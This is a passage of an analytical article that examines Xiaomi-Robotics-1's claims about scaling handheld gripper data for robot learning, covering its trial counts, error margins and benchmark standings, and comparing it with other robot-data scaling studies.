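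A larger model takes longer to compute each chunk of movements. More data makes training more expensive but doesn't slow the robot down, so a company with a 5B model could sensibly prefer more data even if doubling the model would help just as much.

### How many trials were there?

Xiaomi does not state how many trials it ran for these four tasks. In a separate test, it fine-tuned the model on the combined data from four other tasks and ran 10 trials per task.

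The percentages can be used to estimate the number of trials. The three models scored 58, 75 and 92 percent on shoe storage. If each trial counted as a success or a failure and every model had the same number of trials, each had at least 12, which would mean 7, 9 and 11 successes. The same reasoning gives at least 30 for sofa tidying, where 80 and 77 percent would be 24 and 23 successes. Perhaps Xiaomi counted individual cushions there, or ran more trials because each was shorter. With 12 shoe trials each, the 5B and 10B models would differ by two successes on that task, which would account for nearly all of the 4-point difference between them overall.

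Small numbers of trials leave a lot to chance. For two models with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ trials each, the usual 95 percent margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The next table applies this to Xiaomi's results, assuming either 10 or 30 trials per task. A difference smaller than its margin could easily be due to chance.

| Comparison | Difference | Margin with 40 trials per model | Margin with 120 trials per model |
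|---|---|---|---|
| No handheld data and 2,500 hours | 27 points | ±21 | ±12 |
| 2,500 and 20,000 hours | 22 points | ±20 | ±12 |
| 10,000 and 20,000 hours | 6 points | ±20 | ±11 |
| 2B and 5B | 14 points | ±20 | ±12 |
| 5B and 10B | 4 points | ±18 | ±11 |

The gain from having some handheld data exceeds its margin of error in both cases. So does the gain from increasing the data from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, though only barely with 40 trials. Xiaomi would have needed about 430 trials per model, or more than 100 per task, to distinguish the 69 and 75 percent results before and after the last doubling. Yet this 6-point gain is its main evidence that performance "shows no sign of saturation". The steady rise over all four amounts of data makes a real gain more likely than the last two results alone would, but it doesn't show much about how large the last gain was.

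The true margins are probably wider. The formula treats every trial as independent, but trials in the same home share the same lighting and awkward cabinet. Xiaomi does not say how many homes it used, and it reports only one training run for each combination of data and size. Two runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce models of different quality.

The people running the trials can also affect the result, for instance by how neatly they put the shoes back or how soon they give up on a slow attempt. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) finds that keeping operators from knowing which model they are testing significantly reduces human bias. Xiaomi does not mention any such precaution. Such bias could account for a gap of 6 points but hardly for one of 49.

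### From 20,000 to 100,000 hours

It is tempting to extend these results to the full corpus. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 hours takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ doublings. If each added 6 points, as the last one did, the success rate would be

$$75 + 2.3 \times 6 \approx 89 \text{ percent.}$$

This extrapolation assumes that every further doubling of the data adds 6 points. In Xiaomi's results, the earlier doublings added about 8 points each and the last one added 6, which suggests that the gain won't stay constant. A steady relative drop in the failure rate fits the results better. Failures fell from 47 percent of trials at 2,500 hours to 31 percent at 10,000 and 25 percent at 20,000, which is close to a 19 percent drop with each doubling. If that pattern continued, a robot trained on 100,000 hours would fail in about 15 percent of trials and succeed in 85 percent.

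But some failures may have causes that more handheld data can't fix. For example, the recordings contain nothing about driving the robot's base, so more of them won't teach the robot to park closer to the sofa. A third assumption is that a fifth of all trials fail for such reasons, and only the remaining failures become rarer with more data. The table compares the three assumptions, all of which match the 75 percent at 20,000 hours.

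| | 2,500 hours | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's trials | 53% | 69% | not reported |
| Each doubling adds 6 points | 57% | 69% | 89% |
| Failures fall by 19% per doubling | 53% | 69% | 85% |
| A fifth of trials always fail; other failures fall by 43% per doubling | 53% | 71% | 79% |

With so few trials, the existing results can't show which of these projections is right. They differ by at most 4 points within the range Xiaomi tested, and by 10 points at 100,000 hours. Chance adds further uncertainty. Even with 120 trials per model, the last doubling could have added anything from −5 to 17 points. Over 2.3 more doublings, that range would put the success rate at 100,000 hours between 63 and 115 percent, though it can't exceed 100.

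All these estimates also assume that the remaining 80,000 hours are as good as the first 20,000, that the 5B model has enough capacity to learn from them, and that Xiaomi would have the compute to train on them for as many passes. The gain could be close to zero if the extra hours mostly repeat common tasks, or larger than any of the estimates if they include many new homes.

Xiaomi could settle much of this without collecting more data. It already has a model pre-trained on the full corpus, a post-training procedure and four household tasks. Running that model and the 20,000-hour version a few hundred times each in the same unfamiliar homes would show how much the other 80,000 hours help.

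## How the finished model compares with others

Xiaomi compared its finished model with other robot models on four new real-robot tasks and four simulation benchmarks. The results are only indirect evidence about the handheld recordings, because they also depend on the network, the 7,200 hours of Xiaomi's own robot data and the final tuning.

In its technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi also doesn't say which pre-trained checkpoint or which of the three model sizes it used for these tests. It describes Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as trained on more than 100,000 hours of data, so the results probably come from the full corpus. If Xiaomi instead used a version from its scaling experiments, which stopped at 20,000 hours, the scores don't measure the effect of the other 80,000.

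### Learning four new tasks

For the real-robot comparison, Xiaomi fine-tuned its post-trained model by training it further on demonstrations of specific tasks. The robot had to pack a phone and its manual into a box, refill a printer, load a washing machine, and put five requested objects into a box. Xiaomi's own robot data contained none of these tasks.

Xiaomi recorded 144 hours of demonstrations and sampled a quarter of each task's data to make a second set of 36 hours. It fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, on the same sets and gave each model ten trials per task. The table shows the number of successful trials, calculated from the percentages on the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* project page.

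| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Printer refilling | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Laundry loading | 8 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Box packing | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| All 40 trials | 30 (75%) | 16 (40%) | 34 (85%) | 21 (53%) |

The simple margin of error used earlier for the household trials breaks down with results like 10 out of 10, where it comes to zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its limits are

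$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. With 36 hours of demonstrations, the interval is 60 to 86 percent for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and 26 to 55 percent for π0.5. With 144 hours, the intervals are 71 to 93 percent and 37 to 67 percent. They don't overlap in either case, so chance is an unlikely explanation for Xiaomi's overall lead.

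Ten trials are too few to compare the models on a single task. For phone packing with 36 hours of data, 7 successes give a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 89 percent, which overlaps with the 11 to 60 percent for 3 successes. Printer refilling had one fewer success with four times the data.

Xiaomi also gave partial credit for steps completed, such as opening the washing machine or moving the basket to its door. By that measure, its model averaged 90 percent with the smaller set and π0.5 averaged 66 percent, so π0.5 often completed much of a task before failing.

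Xiaomi-Robotics-1 started with an advantage over π0.5 because it had already trained on thousands of hours of data from Xiaomi's two-armed and mobile robots, presumably the same kinds that it controlled in these trials. π0.5 had to learn to control those robots from the new demonstrations. Xiaomi fine-tuned π0.5 with the public procedure from that model's developer, and fine-tuned its own model with the procedure from Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

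Xiaomi fine-tuned the other model in the comparison, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with the same procedure as the new model. It also did worse on average, and it never completed the laundry task with the smaller set. However, Xiaomi started from the pre-trained version of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which lacked the new post-training as well as the handheld data.

π0.5 was also 15 months old by July 2026. Xiaomi cites its successor, π0.7, but reports no test against it.

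### Four simulation benchmarks

Xiaomi came first on all four simulation benchmarks when it introduced the model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 24 kitchen tasks with one arm | 74.5% | World2Act, 72.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | 50 kitchen tasks, some with many steps | 57.4% | ABot-M0.6, 46.6% |
| VLABench | 10 tasks with changes of object, wording or appearance | 59.1% | ERVLA, 53.2% |
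| RoboDojo | 42 tabletop tasks with two arms | 13.93% | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, 8.80% |

Xiaomi gives the RoboCasa365 result as 57.6 percent in the introduction to the technical report, but the results table and the project page list 57.4 percent, which matches the average of the separate task groups.

Xiaomi trained its model on demonstrations from each benchmark before testing it. VLABench provides 500 demonstrations for each of its ten tasks. RoboDojo provides 100 for each of 34 tasks, plus 100 general ones, or about 21 hours in total (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *RoboDojo*, 2026). The scores therefore mostly show how well a model learns to control a simulated robot from a limited number of examples.

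Xiaomi-Robotics-1's 1.9-point lead on RoboCasa is small enough to be chance. Xiaomi ran 100 episodes of each task, 2,400 in all. If the runner-up was tested on as many, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 beat the runner-up, ABot-M0.6, by 10.8 points on RoboCasa365. Nearly 8 of those points came from the 16 tasks, out of 50, that combine skills in ways that don't appear in the training data. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 32.1 percent of attempts at these tasks, compared with 7.9 percent for ABot-M0.6 and 14.9 percent for the best of the other models. On another 16 tasks, which combine skills in ways that do appear in the training data, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 57.1 percent and ABot-M0.6 scored 48.3. The remaining 18 tasks are single skills, such as opening a drawer, and there Xiaomi-Robotics-1 barely beat ABot-M0.6, at 80.2 percent against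 79.4.

Varied pre-training should help most with unfamiliar combinations, so the results on them are probably the best benchmark evidence that the corpus helped. But *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) points out that the official leaderboard entries come from the benchmark's pre-training kitchens. The entries therefore test new combinations in familiar kitchens and don't show how the model would do in an unfamiliar one.

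VLABench tests unfamiliar appearances. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had its biggest lead on the benchmark, 15.2 points, in scenes with changed textures. ERVLA led 58.0 to 55.8 percent when the instructions only implied what the person wanted.

### Memory and open-ended instructions

RoboDojo is much harder, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 failed about six of every seven attempts. Chen and colleagues divide the tasks into five groups, which count equally toward the average.

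| RoboDojo group | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with many steps | 23.67% | 14.92% |
| Precision | 18.83% | 8.00% |
| Changed scenes and objects | 17.00% | 8.39% |
| Memory | 6.56% | 12.11% |
| Open-ended instructions | 3.58% | 0.58% |

In one memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of view, and the robot must later pick out a matching one. Xiaomi's model received only the current images in this test, so it had no record of the first object. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which has a memory component, did almost twice as well. More handheld recordings would not help much on this task unless Xiaomi also changed what the model receives.

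The open-ended tasks have no demonstrations of their own. They apply skills from the other groups to new goals, such as picking up an object that the robot never had to pick up in training. Despite its 100,000 hours of varied handling data, the model succeeded at these tasks about once in 28 attempts, though this was the best result among the ten models in Xiaomi's table. Training on a few dozen benchmark tasks may have made the model less responsive to other instructions. Xiaomi could check this by testing the model as it was before that training.

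### An outside test of the released model

Xiaomi released the model's code and weights in August, which has allowed other groups to run it. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 200 RoboCasa365 scenes, four for each task. It succeeded in 115, or 57.5 percent, almost the same as its leaderboard score. With only 200 scenes, the Wilson interval is 51 to 64 percent, so the close match is partly luck, but the test supports Xiaomi's figure. The result for unseen combinations was also close, at 32.8 percent.

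Shen and colleagues also ran four other models on a subset of 50 scenes. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 60%, RLDX-1 in 40%, WorldDreamer in 36%, GR00T N1.5 in 26% and π0.5 in 16%.

They also examined 193 failures from an earlier run of Xiaomi's model. From these they estimate that 53 percent of its failures were physical, such as missed grasps. In 24 percent, the robot chose the wrong target. For example, when asked to turn on the rear-left burner, it turned the front-left knob. In 19 percent, it lost track of the order of steps or its own progress. In one scene, it had to put two pieces of broccoli into a pot and stir, but it started stirring while one piece was still on the counter.

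Shen and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, supervise the robot. Astra watched the camera images, reworded the instruction when the robot got stuck, and sometimes took over the arm for a while. Successes rose from 115 to 141 of the 200 scenes without any retraining of Xiaomi's model. Some of its failures were evidently due more to poor choices about what to do next than to a lack of recorded movements.

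All of these tests were simulated, so they don't confirm Xiaomi's results in real homes. RoboDojo also has 18 real-robot tasks, which outside laboratories can attempt remotely. Three evaluators score each trial double-blind. *OpenWAM* (2026) includes results on all 18, but Xiaomi reported only the simulated part of the benchmark. Testing Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on the real tasks would be a useful independent check.

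### Standings in late 2026

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 led the RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo leaderboards on 15 July 2026 but has since lost the lead on both. On 3 October it was second on RoboCasa365, behind Paimon-0 at 58.1 percent, according to standings reproduced in *Axiom-0* (Shu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). By early November, at least six entries were ahead of it, according to *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own system led with 85.6 percent, followed by Awomo-0.5I with 64.4.

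Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has fallen further behind on RoboDojo. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (September 2026) reports 23.60 percent for a model called PatchWAM. At the end of October, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, another VLA model, had 34.97 percent, and the highest score that Gao and colleagues list was 68.87 percent. Not every newer model is better, however. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports only 10.49 percent for its model, released in October.

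*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia et al., 2026), a survey from November, gives RoboDojo standings for four groups of tasks, leaving out the open-ended ones. The best VLA model scored 43.44 percent, and the best agent, a general-purpose model that operates the robot through software tools, scored 87.52 percent. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 averages 16.5 percent on the same four groups.

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top average RoboDojo score among trained robot models doubled from 21 to 42 percent within four months of the benchmark's release. These scores include partial credit. A first-place ranking in July is therefore weak evidence of a model's rank a few months later. In September, *OpenWAM* still used Xiaomi's VLABench score of 59.1 percent for comparison.

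HexaShell, the leading system on RoboCasa365, is an agent. GPT-6 Astra writes short programs, a separate vision model outlines the objects, and ordinary geometry converts the outlines into positions for the arm. Without task-specific instructions, HexaShell scored 59.3 percent on RoboCasa365 and 69.9 percent on RoboDojo. To reach 85.6 percent on RoboCasa365, it needed about a page of advice for each task, which another agent had drafted from earlier attempts. On RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, HexaShell scored 79.17 percent, compared with 3.58 percent for Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

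The comparison isn't entirely fair to Xiaomi because the simulation pauses while GPT-6 Astra computes, and Gao and colleagues ran fewer episodes than the official rules require. But HexaShell also succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts on real two-armed robots. It needed no handheld recordings or demonstrations of the tasks, though Dong and colleagues caution that the original training of general-purpose models may have included some robot data.

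### Can the handheld data take the credit?

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 beat π0.5 by 7 points on RoboDojo, 11 on VLABench, 12 on RoboCasa and about 41 on RoboCasa365. The handheld corpus was presumably the same each time, so the size of the lead must also depend on the type of task and the final training. On RoboCasa365, for example, Shen and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 from the benchmark's own team, while Xiaomi tuned its model itself. For VLABench, Xiaomi also trained its model to write out reasoning steps, using a method from ERVLA, the runner-up.

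Comparing Xiaomi's two models removes some of these differences. On RoboDojo, the success rate rose from 4.18 percent with Xiaomi-Robotics-0 to 13.93 percent with Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Handheld data may well account for much of the increase, though the two models differ in other ways.

Xiaomi pre-trained versions of the model on different amounts of handheld data, including none, but has not reported a controlled test in which all of them receive the same benchmark training. Such a test would cost much less in simulation than in homes. With 2,500 episodes per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be at most about 3 points.

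Other groups have improved the released model without more handheld data. Shu and colleagues started from Xiaomi's checkpoint, trained it to represent space better, and added a component that refines the information passed to the movement generator. They used only simulated kitchen demonstrations for this training. The resulting model, Axiom-0, reached 62.3 percent on RoboCasa365 in their own evaluation and 61.6 percent on the leaderboard, a gain of about 5 points. The extra training may account for part of that gain, because they did not train Xiaomi's original design for as long. Supervision by GPT-6 Astra added 13 points, more than Xiaomi's original lead over the runner-up.

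## What other projects found when they added data

Before Xiaomi-Robotics-1 came out, other groups had trained robot models on larger collections and measured the effect of adding data. In November 2025, eight months before Xiaomi's release, the robotics company Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of data. In 2024, researchers in Beijing and Shanghai used UMI grippers to study this effect, and a group at Tsinghua University published a fitted scaling law for UMI data in February 2026. 辛's headline for IT168 nevertheless credits Xiaomi with being the first in China to verify a scaling law for robots.

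### New places or more repetitions?

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, answered a question that Xiaomi's experiments leave open by varying the number of places and objects in the training data separately from the number of demonstrations. They began with two tasks and trained separate models for each. In one, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and sets the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward.

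For each task, the team recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, then 120 in each of 32 places with one object. For a third set, they paired each of 32 places with a different object. They trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects, places or pairs, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations. Testers then scored each model on objects or in places it had not seen, with partial credit for each step and a maximum score of 1. They picked the model for each trial at random and kept the starting positions the same, which limits the bias that could have affected Xiaomi's trials. The project used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials.

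The gap between a model's score $S$ and a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

$$1 - S = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the number of training places, objects or place–object pairs, and $\alpha$ is negative, so the gap shrinks as $X$ grows. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, a number the team did not test. With 32 pairs, the model scored 0.93. If the curve passes through that point, $\alpha$ is about −0.53, and each doubling of the pairs closes about 31 percent of the remaining gap. In Xiaomi's trials, each doubling of hours cut failures by about 19 percent. The tasks and measures differ too much for a firm comparison, but one would expect slower improvement if some of Xiaomi's extra hours came from places already in its data.

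Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 place-object pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32, or 50 per pair. The team also recorded about 6,400 demonstrations using four objects in each of 16 places, but training on 800 of them worked as well as training on them all. Adding places helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

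Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording in as many places as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. Four people spent one afternoon collecting data this way for two new tasks. The resulting models folded towels in 87.5 percent of trials and unplugged chargers in 90 percent, in eight places that were not in the training data.

Xiaomi's corpus averages 59 hours per scenario, enough for 50 twenty-second demonstrations of more than 200 different tasks. If collectors did that many tasks in each scenario, little of the time went to redundant repetition, but if they did only a handful, most of the recording came after the point where Lin and colleagues stopped seeing a benefit. The threshold of 50 may not apply exactly, because each of Lin and colleagues' models learned one fairly simple task, and the researchers expect harder tasks to need more demonstrations.

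They also varied the size of each part of the model separately. Enlarging the image encoder, which processes the camera picture, raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90. Three movement generators, from smallest to largest, scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83. This supports the idea that Xiaomi's improvement from the 2B to the 5B model came mostly from better understanding of the scene.

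### Generalist's 270,000 and 500,000 hours

The corpus most like Xiaomi's belongs to Generalist. According to *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, its 270,000 hours came from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it could have gathered as many hours as Xiaomi's corpus holds in ten weeks. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes Generalist's recording devices as wearable pincers, called "data hands", that capture pictures and small movements. They therefore do much the same job as a UMI gripper.

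Generalist pre-trained models on different amounts of this data, then gave them further training on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting movements fell with more pre-training data on all 16. The company fits a power law to the error $L$ on a given task:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where $D$ is the number of pre-training trajectories, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted to the task. Success on real robots also rose, in blind comparisons that used only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The people and places in the pre-training data did not overlap with those in the task data. But the highest success rates came when Generalist also used all of its task-specific data, more than 550 hours, so the large corpus did not remove the benefit of data for the job at hand.

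In April 2026, Generalist introduced GEN-1, trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. The company said that it used no robot data to pre-train GEN-0 or GEN-1, and that each published GEN-1 result needed only about one hour of robot data. The next table gives the success rates it published for three tasks.

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
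| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The 45-point gain from no pre-training to GEN-0 is close to the 49-point gain Xiaomi found with 20,000 hours. The two companies used different devices, robots and tasks, but both found that pre-training on human recordings makes a large difference.

The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is much weaker evidence about the effect of more data. The corpus less than doubled, and Generalist also changed its pre-training methods, let the model learn from its own attempts on robots, and improved the software that runs it. The company acknowledges that not every task it has tried reaches 99 percent. The results for its next model are also hard to attribute to data. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that prediction error was still falling after eight months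 of pre-training, but Generalist changed the network and the training method during that time.

Generalist claims that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. It trained models on eight datasets from three outside suppliers, some with specific tasks and some in which collectors could do anything they liked. The best and worst datasets differed by less than 5 percent in prediction error. Mixing two of one supplier's datasets gave a higher error than using either alone, but did better on a measure of whether the model's predictions cluster around what the person did. The claim is plausible, but these results don't prove it because the company doesn't give the sizes of the datasets.

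Xiaomi and Generalist both found that more data helps. Xiaomi calls data the primary bottleneck, while Generalist's announcement of GEN-0 has a section titled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist means that it now has a way to collect as much data as it needs.

### When the model is too small

The two companies' results do differ on model size. Generalist measured prediction error on a long task that it had kept out of the training data. Its models with one billion parameters stopped improving early in pre-training, which the company calls "ossification". Those with six and seven billion continued to improve, and the largest did best.

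Xiaomi found only a small difference in prediction error between its three model sizes. But its smallest model had 2.6 billion parameters, so all three may be above the size at which models stall. Generalist also used far more data. A model that can absorb 20,000 hours might not absorb 100,000, and Xiaomi's 2.6- and 5.1-billion-parameter models fall between the sizes Generalist describes. The two results are compatible, but Generalist's makes it risky to assume Xiaomi's finding about model size holds for the full corpus.

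A model called RDT2 offers a more exact way to weigh data against size. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RDT2*, collected more than 10,000 hours of UMI data in over 100 homes with about 100 redesigned grippers. They replaced the 3D-printed parts with stiffer machined ones and the SLAM tracking with infrared tracking, which copes better with fast movement and blank walls. They then trained models of four sizes, passing through the data once, and fitted the formula that Xiaomi did not:

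$$L(N, D) = 2.11 + \frac{4375}{N^{0.44}} + \frac{179}{D^{0.225}}$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters, and $D$ is the amount of data in tokens, the small units into which the software splits images, text and movements. Doubling $N$ shrinks the second term by 26 percent, and doubling $D$ shrinks the third by 14 percent. The table applies the formula to a model with seven billion parameters.

| Tokens of data | Loss due to model size | Loss due to limited data | Saved by doubling the model | Saved by doubling the data |
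|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100 billion | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1 trillion | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With little data, collecting more is clearly better than enlarging the model. At a trillion tokens, limited data still accounts for more of the loss than limited model size, but doubling the model would help as much as doubling the data. So if data is the bottleneck at one scale, it may not be with five times as much.

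The formula predicts training loss, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a similar one to the robots' success rates. The models saw each token only once, so the loss reflects data that was new to them, but that data came from the same homes as the rest.

The RDT2 team tested whether handheld data alone can be enough to train a robot. With no robot data in training, RDT2 controlled unfamiliar arms in three unfamiliar laboratory scenes. It picked up and placed objects, wiped tables, pressed buttons and shook things, following new instructions about new objects. The team ran 256 trials in most experiments and concedes that the success rate was not high. The results suggest that handheld data alone can be enough for simple tasks, but they don't show that a robot trained this way could tidy a sofa.

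### Robot data and head-camera video

The same pattern appears with teleoperated data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, which Ant Lingbo trained on about 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of two-armed robot. As the team increased the pre-training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, success on 25 real-robot tasks rose with no sign of levelling off. Results on three different robots followed roughly the same trend.

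By July, the company had a second version, presented in *From Foundation to Application* (2026), with about 60,000 hours of data: 50,000 from robots and 10,000 from egocentric video. Teleoperation is expensive, but a company willing to pay for it can evidently collect more than a few thousand hours.

Several groups have also tested egocentric video. *EgoScale* (2026) covers 1,000 to 20,000 hours and reports that the lowest prediction error at each size follows a log-linear law, which has the form

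$$L = a - b \ln D$$

Under such a law, every doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, $b \ln 2$. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.9983, where 1 would mean that every point lies on the line. Performance on real robots improved as the error fell. *Motus2* (2026) finds the same relation for 2,000 to 20,000 hours of stereo video, and *HumanScale* (2026) finds it for 100 to 5,000 hours, measured after further training on robots.

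A log-linear law can't hold forever, because it would eventually predict an error below zero. Over a twentyfold range of dataset sizes it looks much like a power law, but the two give different forecasts for larger datasets. So even a near-perfect fit up to 20,000 hours is a poor guide to the error at 100,000.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a better-controlled robot test than most. It compares versions trained on 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of egocentric video, with each subset containing the one before. All versions used the same robot and simulation data. Success on four real tasks rose with every increase in video, and the first quarter of the video brought a large gain. Unlike in Xiaomi's trials, all versions trained for the same number of steps, so the extra video is a more likely cause of the improvement.

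Some video collections are now larger than Xiaomi's corpus. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites Dyna-2, whose developers used a million hours of human video and found gains in both predicting robot movements and performing robot tasks. The 125,000 hours of video behind BAAI's Orca are harder to compare because they lack movement data. A model can learn from such video how a scene changes when someone opens a drawer, but it needs other data to learn which gripper movement opens it.

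### Why the hours cannot be added up

The table puts the main scaling studies side by side.

| Source | Type of data | Range tested | Main measure | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | UMI | 1 to 32 places or objects | Robot scores | Power law for places and objects; repetition levels off |
| Generalist (GEN-0) | Wearable pincers | Up to 270,000 hours | Prediction error, robot success | Power law for error; success rises |
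| Liu and colleagues | UMI | Up to about 10,000 hours | Training loss | Power law for data and model size |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | UMI | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Prediction error, robot success | Both improve; gains in success shrink |
| Wu and colleagues | Teleoperated robots | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Robot success | Rises throughout |
| *EgoScale* | Egocentric video | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Prediction error, robot performance | Log-linear fall in error |
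| *Motus2* | Stereo egocentric video | 2,000 to 20,000 hours | Prediction error | Log-linear fall |
| *HumanScale* | Egocentric video | 100 to 5,000 hours | Prediction error | Log-linear fall |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | Egocentric video | 0 to 7,831 hours | Robot success | Rises at every step |

All of these projects found that a larger or more varied collection helped, up to the largest they tried, so Xiaomi's result is very unlikely to be a quirk of its own recordings or robots. Generalist's study is the only one in the table that goes beyond 20,000 hours, and it gives some reason to expect that Xiaomi's other 80,000 hours helped too. However, groups that find no benefit from their data have less reason to publish, so there may be less agreement than there appears to be.

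The studies disagree about whether prediction error is a good guide to robot performance. Xiaomi, Generalist and *EgoScale* all report that models with lower errors also did better on robots. Lin and colleagues found that the error often failed to track real performance, and used scores from robot trials instead. Both findings can be right, because the error is probably more useful for comparing models with very different pre-training data than for comparing similar models for one task.

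The projects also disagree about how many hours of one kind of data can replace an hour of another. In *HumanNet* (2026), a model first trained on 1,000 hours of egocentric video did about as well as one first trained on 100 hours of robot data, and slightly better on some groups of tasks. Both models were then trained on the same 34 hours of robot demonstrations before being compared, again by prediction error. This suggests that about ten hours of video can replace one hour of robot data. *HumanScale* reports that egocentric video can be more effective than the same number of hours of robot data.

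Variety is probably part of the explanation. HumanScale uses video chosen to cover many objects, skills and places, and credits that variety for the gains. An hour of robot data from one laboratory can easily contain less new material.

The amount of activity in an hour of data also varies. In Chi and colleagues' cup task, people were fastest with their bare hands and slowest by teleoperation. But a recording of a bare hand needs more conversion before a two-fingered robot can use it.

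How closely the training data matches the final robot also matters. Wu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on 100 tasks with each of four robots. It succeeded in 14 percent of trials on the Galaxea R1Pro, about as many as π0.5, but in only 3 to 6 percent on the other three, where π0.5 did clearly better. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of Galaxea data in GR00T's pre-training. Since an hour of data from a well-matched robot can be worth many hours from a poorly matched one, hours alone don't show whether Xiaomi's collection (100,000 hours), Generalist's (500,000) or Ant Lingbo's (60,000) is the most useful.

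### Changing the pictures instead of the movements

If variety matters more than repetition, it may be cheaper to add variety to existing recordings than to make new ones. Xiaomi tried this with an image and video generator that it introduced in the same month as Xiaomi-Robotics-1. *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (2026) describes how the 38-billion-parameter model changes the background, table surface or lighting in a robot's camera images. Depth maps, which give the distance to each point in the image, keep the objects and the robot in place, so the recorded movements still fit the new images. A language model wrote 1,000 descriptions each for backgrounds, surfaces and lighting, and the software combined them at random.

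Xiaomi collected about 40 hours of robot demonstrations for each of three tasks: storing earphones, folding a towel and packing a box. It trained one version of π0.5 on these recordings alone and another on the same recordings plus about 40 hours of repainted copies. The tests used unfamiliar tablecloths and difficult lighting, including coloured light and disco-ball effects. The version trained with the repainted copies averaged 63.2 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for the other.

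These figures measure only task progress, which gives credit for each completed step, so a robot that folds a towel halfway and stops still adds to the score. Xiaomi's summary incorrectly calls them success rates. Each version had nine trials per task in the difficult conditions, or 27 in all. With so few trials, the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 26 points, about the size of the gain. The improvement is probably real, since it appeared in all three tasks, but its size is uncertain.

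The repainted data didn't help under familiar conditions, and progress fell slightly on some tasks. This makes sense because the copies contain no new movements. The method can teach a robot to ignore a patterned tablecloth, but not to open a cupboard whose door slides instead of swinging. Xiaomi also didn't compare the 40 repainted hours with 40 more real hours recorded in new places, which would have shown how far generated variety can replace real variety.

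### Sending collectors where the model is weak

*SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds variety by changing what people record. It starts with a model that can already do a task moderately well. A collector wearing a headset does the task with two UMI grippers, while a remote server receives the images and predicts what the model would do. The predictions take about 0.3 seconds to arrive, but the collector doesn't have to wait. The software matches the predictions to the movements the collector made in the meantime and looks for disagreement.

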